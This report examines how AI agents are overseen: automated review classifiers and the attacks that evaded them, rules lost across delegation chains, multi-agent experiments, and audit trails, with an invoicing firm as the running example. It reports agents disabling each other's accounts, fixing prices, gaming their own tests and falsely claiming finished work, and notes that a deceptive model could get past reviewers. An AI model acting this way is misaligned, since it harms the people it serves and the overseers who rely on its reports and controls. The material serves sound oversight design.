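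Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those that the earlier version had missed, but it missed a few that the earlier version had caught. OpenAI's testers also misled Auto-review, and the company does not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

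Anthropic has also tried to compare the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

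This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes one engineer who uses auto mode for most things but checks every action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, the manual sessions had more potential for serious harm from the start. Both percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flags auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm will look smaller even if the amount of harm is the same. The grading model may also misread a user's consent in the same way as the reviewing model, and so overlook some of auto mode's failures.

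### Whether automated review is still human oversight

The strongest argument for automated review is that it often adds a check where people would not have reviewed carefully themselves. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off the checks or told the harness to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions, many broad enough to allow almost any program to run. OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff.

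The classifier also removes a person from each decision. Anthropic's documentation describes it as reviewing actions "instead of you". Precise rules or an approved plan still reflect the owner's judgement. But if the owner has only typed "clear the unpaid invoices", the agent has to guess what that means, and a second model has to guess whether the agent's interpretation is acceptable.

The two models may guess wrong in the same way because they read the same vague sentence and often come from the same company. In Yang and colleagues' test of Qwen Code, the same model did both jobs. Anthropic's experiment gives little evidence that adding a human reviewer would solve this. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and human testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Their overall rate was 13.6%, which suggests that the commands the software missed were also harder for people to catch. If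 both had checked every command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the software alone.

A person who knows something the software doesn't could add far more than the testers, who had no such knowledge. A bookkeeper, for example, may know that a supplier never sends bills in August. People also make different mistakes from one another, whereas a widely used automated reviewer has the same gap for every customer, so a criminal who finds it can exploit it repeatedly. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review can't protect against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing, because the request it submits could look harmless.

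Anthropic writes the instructions that determine how the classifier interprets consent, and the default list of what to block. Organisations and individual users can add to the list. An employee's personal exception can override one of the organisation's ordinary block rules, but not an outright ban set by an administrator. The defaults assume that the agent is doing software development, so a firm that used a similar reviewer for payments would have to write most of its own rules. As the vendor, Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions. Vorwerck presents it as a benefit that Claude now works nine times longer between them.

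The evidence supports using software rather than a tired person at a prompt to review large numbers of routine actions, but not the few decisions that depend on something only a person knows or where a mistake would be very serious. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and another of Vorwerck's customers does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

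### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The table applies the catch rates from these studies to show how many of the ten would get through. The studies used different tasks, so the rows are illustrations and can't be ranked against each other.

| Reviewer and conditions | Catch rate | Dangerous actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Person, short session with plain-language prompts (Yan) | 60% | 4.0 |
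| Person, whole experiment (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | 5% | 9.5 |
| Software, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 89% | 1.1 |
| Software, real cases of overstepping (Anthropic) | 83% | 1.7 |
| Software, vague request (Yang and colleagues) | 7–46% | 5.4–9.3 |
| Software, limits stated in full (Yang and colleagues) | 74–92% | 0.8–2.6 |

The conditions of review matter about as much as whether the reviewer is a person or a program. A person given few, clear prompts does better than software that has to guess the limits.

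A reviewer can also block safe actions. If the software wrongly blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 safe actions, it raises about 40 false alarms while stopping about nine dangerous actions. Most of the false alarms do little harm if the agent can find another route. A person who rejected 3% of prompts, as Claude Code's users do, would turn down 300 actions. With a catch rate of 13.6%, only one or two of those would be dangerous.

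At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a person who checked everything the software allows would stop only about one extra dangerous action per 175,000 approvals. Concentrating the person's effort on the riskiest actions works much better. The invoice firm makes 10,000 payments in ten months, about 100 of them to changed accounts. Suppose all ten dangerous payments are among those 100. If the bookkeeper phones each of these suppliers and catches 90% of the false requests, one gets through. If software has already caught 89% and the bookkeeper's misses are independent of the software's, the expected number falls to about 0.1, for at most 100 phone calls.

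### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The invoice firm can run a small version of Anthropic's experiment. Once a day, the owner picks a genuine payment and changes what the bookkeeper sees, perhaps by altering the account number or raising the amount above the order total. Whatever the bookkeeper answers, the software cancels that request, reveals the test and then shows the real payment, so no money can go to the wrong place. The errors should resemble the ones the firm fears most, and they should vary, or the bookkeeper will learn to look for only one kind.

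The bookkeeper should know that tests happen, but not when. The owner should use the results to fix the prompts and the workload, and promise not to use them in a performance review. Otherwise the bookkeeper has a reason to reject anything unusual, which would raise the catch rate while delaying good payments. The owner should also count those wrongly rejected payments. Regular tests may make the bookkeeper more alert for as long as they continue, so the measured catch rate will probably be somewhat higher than the actual rate would be without testing.

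The owner should record how many prompts came before each test. The firm has nearly fifty payments a day, so a bookkeeper who approves them all in one sitting ends close to the number of prompts at which Anthropic's testers were catching 5%. About 20 tests early in a session and 20 late in one would probably reveal a fall from 80% to 40%, and the firm could collect them in two months. Detecting a fall from 17% to 5% would take about 100 of each, but a reviewer who starts at 17% should be given different work anyway. If the rate drops after thirty payments, the bookkeeper should approve no more than thirty in one sitting. The owner can also use the measured rate in the calculation of when a review is worth doing.

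The owner should run the same tests on an automated reviewer, with the bank disconnected. The tests should also include ordinary payments, to measure how often the reviewer blocks them, and some cases that depend on a rule the owner has never written down. Each miss in those cases identifies a rule to add to the written grant of authority. Since vendors often change their models and default rules, the firm should repeat the tests after each update. Comparing the errors missed by the bookkeeper and the software will show whether each catches what the other misses.

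The firm can then have the agent produce a single plan each morning, listing the bills it proposes to pay or hold. Changed accounts, missing orders and other oddities go at the top, with the original documents attached. The bookkeeper edits and approves the plan, and software then blocks any payment that differs from it in recipient, account or amount. Claude Code already lets programmers work in a similar way, by approving a plan and leaving the individual actions to auto mode.

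The software has to make that comparison because people tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan. A separate program should also list every bill that arrived, so that the bookkeeper can see what the agent left out. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage with them but does not show how many mistakes they find. The owner should therefore plant errors in the plans too. If the bookkeeper misses half of the changed accounts at the top of the page, the plan is too long or shows too little, and the firm should fix that before it raises the agent's $500 limit.

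## Limiting agents that create and instruct other agents

An agent that can create sub-agents can hand them parts of its task, and they may be able to create more. This forms a delegation chain from the principal through one or more agents to whoever acts. The owner instructed only the first agent, and a bookkeeper can approve the invoice agent's morning plan without knowing that other agents produced most of it.

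### How a lead agent divides the work

Suppose 200 scanned invoices arrive and the invoice agent, acting as the lead agent, splits them among twenty sub-agents. It writes each sub-agent an instruction, such as "read these ten invoices and return the supplier, amount, due date and bank details". The harness runs a sub-agent on each instruction, and the lead agent merges the sub-agents' summaries into one payment list.

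The owner usually sees only the original request and the final report. In between, the lead agent decides how many sub-agents to create, what to tell them and, in some harnesses, which model and tools each one gets. Vaughan (2026) reports in the blog post *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* that Codex no longer shows users the instructions that pass between a parent agent and its sub-agents.

Information can get lost both on its way to a sub-agent and on its way back. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent designed software for businesses and a sub-agent wrote the code using only the lead's written instructions. The exact names of the input or output fields were lost in about 10% of builds, although the strongest models avoided this. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a lead that sent another agent to the World Bank's website for growth figures. The site's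 rules against automated visitors stopped the page from opening, and a lead learns of such a failure only if the other agent reports it. If a sub-agent at the invoice firm guesses the amount on an unreadable scan, the lead receives a number that looks like all the others.

### DeepMind's proposal for delegation chains

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose rules for delegation chains in which each link can be a person or an AI agent. They argue that delegating work also transfers authority to act, as well as responsibility and accountability for the result.

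Under their rule for splitting tasks, an agent should delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the agent should keep splitting the task until each part can be verified with an available check. For example, "Sort out the courier's account" is too vague to verify, but the agent could split it into listing every courier invoice since March, finding the delivery record for each and adding up the invoices that have none.

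Some questions, such as whether a late delivery deserves a discount, stay subjective however finely the agent divides them. The proposal lets the agent assign those questions to a person. The final answer can also be wrong even when every part is correct. For example, all three courier tasks could be done perfectly without anyone noticing that the courier had already refunded half the money.

When agent A delegates a task to B, and B passes part of it to C, A has no agreement with C and may be unable to monitor it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report. A then checks B's own work and whether B verified C's properly. They would also have A hold B responsible for any loss caused by C's mistakes. Similarly, a bookkeeper who reads the lead agent's summary depends on how well the lead checks its sub-agents.

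For long chains, the proposal adds "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The invoice agent has no money of its own to cover a loss, so its accepting liability means little unless its vendor or an insurer agrees to pay.

An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. The lead invoice agent can read the mailbox and pay bills of up to $500, but a sub-agent that reads ten scans needs access only to those scans. If hidden text in a fraudulent invoice misleads this sub-agent, it may return false figures, but it cannot pay anyone. Tomašev and colleagues would also limit which permissions an agent can pass on, and cancel access for every agent in the chain if one starts behaving suspiciously.

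Tomašev and colleagues also warn about the "zone of indifference", a term from management research for orders that people carry out without thinking. For an AI agent, this zone covers almost any request that does not trigger its safety training or break its system instructions. A harmful request can therefore pass down a chain without any agent examining it. Suppose the owner tells a lead agent to "get the overdue bills down before the audit". The lead agent has one sub-agent list the overdue bills, another work out later due dates and another enter those dates in the records. Each instruction looks like routine office work, but together they falsify the accounts. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests like the owner's or ask a person to confirm them.

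The framework is a proposal based largely on research into human organisations and established computer security practice, though other researchers' experiments are relevant to parts of it. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that a team of agents can behave worse than its members do alone. Jones (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*, using two software projects and ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as someone else's, which is close to the zone of indifference.

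In Jones's tests, more capable models did not consistently close the gap, and having agents criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system did work, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety document for the team. A firm that uses sub-agents should therefore assign one of them to check the combined result, instead of asking all of them to be careful.

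### How often a rule survives the hand-offs

Suppose the owner requires the bookkeeper to phone a supplier before anyone pays into that supplier's changed bank account. Let r be the probability that a hand-off passes this rule to the next agent as a requirement. If hand-offs are independent, the rule survives n of them with probability rⁿ.

If each hand-off preserves the rule with probability r = 0.98, the probability that the rule is still present after five hand-offs is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. About one chain in ten therefore ends with an agent that does not have the rule. If the lead instructs 200 sub-agents directly, the probability that all of them receive the rule is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.02.

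| Chance that one hand-off keeps the rule | Chance that it survives five in a row | Chance that at least one of 200 sub-agents loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | Almost 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.18 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.02 |

The 98% figure assumes that each sub-agent's instruction loses the rule independently. If the lead instead writes one instruction and copies it to all 200 sub-agents, either all of them get the rule or none do. The chance of any loss falls to 2%, but a loss now affects all 200. On average, four sub-agents lack the rule in both cases. Copying still has an advantage, because the bookkeeper can read one instruction before it goes out but could hardly read 200.

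The figure of 0.98 is only an example. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations to measure what happens to a rule during a hand-off. In each trial, a reviewing agent correctly identified a step that was required before an action could go ahead, such as a security review before sharing a document. A model then wrote a hand-off note, which another agent used to decide what to do.

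When the note stated the restriction directly, it was never lost and no agent took a forbidden action. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of the notes no longer presented the restriction as binding, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9% of trials. When the note left the problem for someone else to deal with, agents took the forbidden action in 60.8% of trials. The restriction sometimes remained in the text, as in one note that mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

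These percentages don't measure how often agents lose rules in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues designed the hand-offs to weaken the restriction and told the final agent not to stop for a mere caveat. Light summarising weakened a quarter of the notes but led to no forbidden actions. The value of r evidently depends on how the lead writes the note. Adding a label that marked the restriction as a stop cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the name of the missing approval left it at 73.4%. The invoice agent should therefore tell a sub-agent "STOP: do not pay until the bookkeeper confirms" rather than "bookkeeper's confirmation pending".

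Even when a rule is passed on intact, the agent that receives it can follow it less reliably as a long job goes on. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), a Mistral model obeyed one prohibition 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 20% at the twenty-fifth, but it included a required incident number every time. Its compliance with other prohibitions held up much better, so the rate of decline varies between rules even for a single model.

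### Enforcing the rule in shared software

The payment tool already blocks payments to changed accounts until the bookkeeper approves them, and it can do this no matter which agent makes the request. A sub-agent that never received the rule can request such a payment, but it won't go through without the bookkeeper's approval.

Suppose one in ten sub-agents that lose the rule comes across a changed account and tries to pay it. With r = 0.98 and independent hand-offs, each of the 200 sub-agents has a 0.2% chance of making a forbidden attempt, and the chance of at least one attempt is about 33%. If the tool fails to block one forbidden payment in a thousand, the chance that any gets through is about 0.04%. Even if all 200 sub-agents lost the rule, that chance would be about 2%.

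This again assumes that the errors are independent. If a programming mistake makes the tool compare only the last four digits of an account number, it will let through every changed account number with the same last four digits. Because the firm is relying on one piece of software instead of 200 instructions, testing is easier but a mistake is more serious. Agents still have to pass on in words any rules that software can't check, such as "don't pay for poor work".

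Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit from checking permissions just before the action. They used a set of mostly damaged hand-off notes that had led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of trials. When they gave the final agent a simulated permission lookup, it took no forbidden actions in 128 trials. The notes were still damaged, so they could have misled any later agent without such a lookup. The invoice firm should have someone investigate each payment the tool blocks, because a blocked payment may mean that a sub-agent is working without the rule.

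### What happens when agents work as a team

Larger teams have further problems because their members depend on one another or compete for the same resources. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on the company's models. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

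This overstates the advantage of teamwork, because about half of the flaws the team found were in parts of the software that the separate agents weren't told to search. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. But the two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so running both would find more than either alone.

When several agents search for flaws, one agent's miss does not hinder the others, but building a single product requires much more coordination. Anthropic gave teams of up to 80 agents 12 hours to make an online fantasy game. Some teams organised themselves, some had set roles and some had an agent as chief executive. All three arrangements produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players.

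Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one early test, 18 of 30 agents gave their work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents with no other way to coordinate had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They set up programs that retried 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. When three to eight agents sold the same goods, they fixed prices if they could talk privately, and matched each other's prices to the penny if they could not talk at all.

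Sub-agents that are copies of the same model can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If twenty copies read an invoice in a supplier's new layout, they may all mistake the order number for the amount. A model from another company, or a program that adds up the line items, would be a better check than another copy.

Merging results creates another risk. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two people to hire. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents held favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice, then each voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

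At the invoice firm, three sub-agents might find a matching order, delivery note and bill, while another finds an email saying that the goods were returned. A lead agent that follows the majority would pay the bill. The sub-agents should report any evidence against payment and its source document, and the lead should hold the bill if even one objection is unresolved.

Conflicting instructions caused the worst behaviour. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Newer models recovered better. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.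 Anthropic had set up the conflict and given the agents enough access to lock each other out, and the invoice firm can avoid both conditions.

### When each person has a separate agent

Conflicts can also arise when agents faithfully serve different people. At the invoice firm, the bookkeeper, the purchasing manager and the sales manager might each have an agent that spends from the same account. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each person a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. It tested up to five models per setting and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

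In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

In group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team of separate agents did. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent responsible for placing it. But the request was in that agent's prompt when it placed the order or booking in only 47% to 67% of these runs, because an agent could act before the harness had shown it the message.

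Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block. Letting only a lead agent place the order worked no better than rerunning the case unchanged. A lead agent did help with the shared budget, and with four or eight users, a lead told to create the most value outperformed the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

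The researchers designed these scenarios so that people's requests would conflict. Separate agents may do little harm when there is enough for everyone. A single agent also needs everyone's information, and somebody has to decide whose request it should favour. That arrangement would be unacceptable between a buyer and a seller. But inside the invoice firm, where the owner can set priorities, one agent should probably control all payments. The managers' agents can send it requests, and the payment tool can block payments until that agent has received them all.

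### Why a proof needs less supervision than an invoice

The largest team in these studies, 1,000 agents at Anthropic, reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with very little direction (Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A formal proof is one that a computer can check step by step, in this case using the programming language Lean.

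Anthropic gave a lead agent and 999 helpers 60 statements to prove, along with the definitions they used, a one-sentence sketch of the usual approach and 47 smaller results from an earlier formal proof. The lead divided up the work, and the agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a database. They finished in 28.7 hours. The earlier proof, published in September, had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The new proof was a seventh as long and took a third as many output tokens, though the borrowed results gave the team a head start.

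Anthropic put each agent in its own sandbox, with no internet access. The agents could reach the model, the shared files and the database only through a gateway outside the sandboxes. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Martin and colleagues write that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents. The finished proof does not show how well these layers would stop an agent that tried to get past them.

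Light supervision is reasonable here because Lean checks the whole proof with little computation, no matter which of the 1,000 agents wrote a line or how many hand-offs came before it. If an agent loses an instruction or makes a false claim, the team wastes time, but Lean rejects the false proof. The agents couldn't make the job easier by changing the theorem, because Anthropic had fixed the statements in advance. A failed attempt wastes only computing time. But Lean does not check how the agents behaved while producing the proof, so Anthropic still needed the sandboxes and monitoring.

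Few other tasks come with such a check, and agents are not yet good at making their own. Srivastava and colleagues had models build agents for business tasks and improve them using tests the models wrote. In 86 of 132 builds, the new agent reached a near-perfect score on its builder's tests. For Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points per build on these tests but only 3.2 on independent tests. In the single improvement step analysed for an agent that checks supplier invoices, the score on the builder's tests rose by 54.9 points and the independent score did not change.

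Parts of the invoice job resemble a proof. A program can check that the line items add up to the total a sub-agent read from a scan, and a misreading does no harm until somebody pays, so the owner can let many sub-agents read invoices with little supervision. But no program can prove that the firm owes the money, and the firm can't reverse a bad payment as easily as Anthropic could discard a bad proof.

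### Limits for the invoice firm

The harness should limit both the number of sub-agents and how many levels deep delegation can go. If every agent may create ten others, three levels of delegation allow 1,110 sub-agents (10 + 100 + 1,000). If only the lead agent can create sub-agents, the limit is ten, and every instruction passes through only one hand-off. On an ordinary day with fifty invoices, the firm may not need any sub-agents.

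The budget should cover the whole team, including every sub-agent. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. Each session cost about $10, so a per-session limit might never have stopped the work. The daily payment cap should also cover the whole team, since ten sub-agents with a cap of $10,000 each could pay out $100,000 a day.

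No sub-agent should have wider permissions than its parent or keep its permissions longer. The harness should enforce this when it creates the sub-agent, because a lead agent that has misunderstood its own authority will pass on the mistake. At the invoice firm, sub-agents should read only the documents assigned to them, and the lead should be the only agent with the payment tool. The limits on what the lead can pay then apply to the whole team.

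Finally, a single stop control has to reach every agent. Closing a gateway like Anthropic's would cut all the agents off from the model at once, but programs they had already started might keep running. The agents in the job-queue experiment had set up programs that kept sending requests automatically. The invoice firm's stop control should therefore also shut down the machines the agents run on, cancel their bank access and hold any pending payments.

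## Keeping records that let others check the agent's work

A firm that stops an agent still has to find out what the agent has already done. Suppose the invoice agent pays a courier $420, and two weeks later the courier phones to say the money never arrived. The bookkeeper has to find out which account received it, why the agent chose that account and whether anyone authorized the payment. By then the agent has handled hundreds of other bills, and its context window no longer contains this one.

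An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct who authorised an action and within what limits, what the agent saw and did, and who or what checked it. It should also help the courier dispute the result.

### Following one payment from permission to complaint

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose testing such a record by following one action through seven stages. The table applies these stages to the courier's payment, using invented details.

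| Stage | Question | Record of the $420 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and until when? | The owner's grant of authority, version 3, valid until 31 March |
| Action | Which step had the consequence? | A transfer to the account ending 8841 at 9:14 |
| Trace | What connects the request to the result? | The bill, order and delivery note as the agent read them, and the bank's confirmation |
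| Checkpoint | Where could someone or something still have stopped it? | The payment tool's check just before the transfer; no person had to approve a bill this small |
| Validation | What independent evidence did the checker use? | Supplier records that the agent cannot edit |
| Recovery | How can the firm repair a mistake? | The bank's procedure for recalling a payment |
| Contestation | How can an affected person get a review? | A reference number sent to the courier, with the bookkeeper's phone number |

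All seven entries have to refer to the same payment. The firm might keep a written grant, a bank statement and a file of complaints, and still be unable to connect them. If the owner has changed the grant twice since January and the log doesn't record which version applied, nobody can tell whether the agent broke a rule.

Shi and DiFranzo distinguish observable systems from answerable ones. People can see what an observable system did. If the system is also answerable, someone can question an action, have it judged and get a mistake corrected. A firm that stores every tool call for ten years has a very observable agent, but the firm isn't answerable to a courier who can't find out whom to ask about a missing payment.

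Shi and DiFranzo examined 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation, to see how well public documents cover these stages. Of the 63 sources, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described the records of its actions. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, four described an independent checker, and two described a way to recover. One clearly explained how someone could contest an action, and it was about AI design in general.

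These counts don't show how many products lack such controls. A complaints process is largely irrelevant to a research paper on what an agent can do, and companies may have controls they don't publish. One person did the main coding, and many sources got partial credit, including 28 for contestation. Still, a firm choosing an agent often has only the public documents, so it should ask the vendor about anything missing from them.

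Keeping more logs won't necessarily make the firm more answerable. Detailed logs can expose private information and become a way to monitor staff, and they would be of little use to the courier. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each reader a different view of the same record. The courier needs the payment's status, the reason for it and a contact. An outside auditor also needs the version of the grant, the software versions and any overrides. If both views carry the same reference number, the firm can check one against the other.

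### A credential that names the person, the agent and the limits

If the agent signs in to the bank with the owner's password, the bank's records will show that the owner paid the courier. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a credential that would let the bank verify that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent represents, and what that person has allowed it to do.

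They start from two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. For example, a calendar app can read someone's flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds an ID token, a statement of who the user is, digitally signed by the service that handles the login. Anyone who trusts that service can check the signature, and the check fails if the token has been altered.

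South and colleagues keep the user's ID token and add two more. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. A delegation token, signed by the user, refers to the other two tokens and specifies what the agent may do. It should also include an expiry time for that authority or a way to check whether the user has withdrawn it, and it can include an address for sending logs.

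At the invoice firm, the process would work like this:

1. The owner logs in to the identity service and registers the invoice agent there.
2. The owner signs a delegation token that lets this agent pay existing suppliers up to $500 a bill and $10,000 a day until 31 March.
3. The agent asks the bank to pay the courier $420 and attaches the tokens.
4. The bank checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation token names this owner and this agent, and makes sure that it is still valid.
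5. The bank compares the request with the limits, makes the payment and records it with the token's number.

When the courier phones, the bookkeeper can ask the bank for a record that the agent could not edit. The record shows which account received the money and that the agent made the payment under the owner's grant. If the agent had asked to pay $5,000, the bank would have refused, even if a fraudulent email had convinced the agent that the payment was urgent.

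South and colleagues rely mainly on limits that ordinary software can enforce. They suggest having a model translate the user's instructions into precise rules, which the user then corrects and approves.

A valid credential shows that the agent was allowed to pay the courier, but not that the firm owed the money. It doesn't record which documents the agent read, so the firm has to keep those documents itself. The owner may also have signed the token without understanding it, just as people click through approval prompts.

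Delegation chains are harder to record. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person gives consent at the time and access is handed off only once, from an app to a service. But an agent may act hours later and use several services for one task. Developers who use OAuth unchanged have to let the agent reuse the person's own token or give it a broad, permanent key. Both make it harder to tell later who did what.

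### What has been adopted so far

According to *AI Identity*, no widely used token contained a delegation chain that others could verify as of April 2026. Several groups are working on parts of the problem. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a token that names the user, the agent, its model and the purpose of the delegation. The sample token lists an email assistant's abilities, which include reading and drafting messages but not sending them.

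The working group that maintains OAuth discussed proposals for agents this autumn, but Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, stresses that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. The US standards agency NIST (2026) asked for comments in February on how to identify, authorise and audit agents. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, says the agency received over 600 formal responses and now plans a demonstration project. Some companies are acting before a standard exists. In September, Jadhav (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia had added controls on agents' identity and authority to its own platform.

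The record-keeping design for payments is more detailed. In April, Google gave its Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, and Mastercard contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that the protocol records a user's permission in signed "mandates". A checkout mandate covers what to buy, and a payment mandate covers how to pay. Each is "open" while it contains only general conditions, such as a budget, and "closed" once it is tied to a specific purchase and amount.

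With a similar system for invoices, the owner could sign an open mandate for bills up to $500, and the agent could close it for the courier's $420 bill. In a dispute, the bank could compare the open mandate with the closed one. Version 0.2 of the protocol, announced in Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, supports payments with no person present. But the protocol is designed for shopping, and the alliance planned to review and develop it further. In September the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no reliable way to confirm who was behind an agent's transaction.

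The invoice firm can get much of the benefit now by giving the agent its own restricted bank login. The firm should also number each version of the grant and record that number with every payment.

### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Agents often misreport their work, so asking the agent is the easiest way to find out what happened to the courier's payment, but an unreliable one. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 failures in the Reddit posts they studied. Their taxonomy, MANDATE, sorts 23 categories of failure into seven groups. The last two columns of the table give examples for the invoice firm.

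| Kind of failure | Share of reported failures | Example | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasting time or money, or stopping too soon | 29.0% | Reads the same scan for three hours | The log of running time and cost |
| Ignoring instructions or the plan | 26.8% | Pays a bill that the approved plan held back | A comparison of the plan with the payments |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reports a payment that it never made | The bank statement |
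| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Emails a supplier without permission | The mail server's log |
| Social failings, such as overconfidence | 6.8% | Claims to be certain of an unreadable amount | The original scan |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Sends one supplier another's prices | The record of outgoing messages |
| Meeting a target but missing its purpose | 1.9% | Marks disputed bills as settled to clear the list | Suppliers' complaints |

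Agents reporting actions they had not taken made up 10.3% of the failures. In one case, an agent said it had finished updating a set of 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. The ranking of failures on Reddit was essentially uncorrelated with how many of the 73 experienced users in the follow-up had encountered each one.

Across the 23 categories, those users tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice. The correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. The failures they considered both severe and hard to notice included false reports of completed actions. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and some may have rated a failure as severe because they doubted they would notice it.

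*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents fail. The agents had email accounts and file storage, and could run commands. Several reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually reset the email program on its own machine, with the researcher's approval, and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A log of the agent's commands could have shown that the reset ran, but someone had to check the mailbox to learn that the email was still there. Similarly, the invoice firm should check the bank's records before accepting that a bill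 has been paid.

The agents could also edit their own memory files and daily logs. At the invoice firm, the harness and the bank should write the records, and the agent should not have permission to change them. Shapira and colleagues deliberately gave their agents broad access and did not follow the software's security recommendations. They were looking for examples of failure, so the study doesn't show how often agents make false reports in ordinary use.

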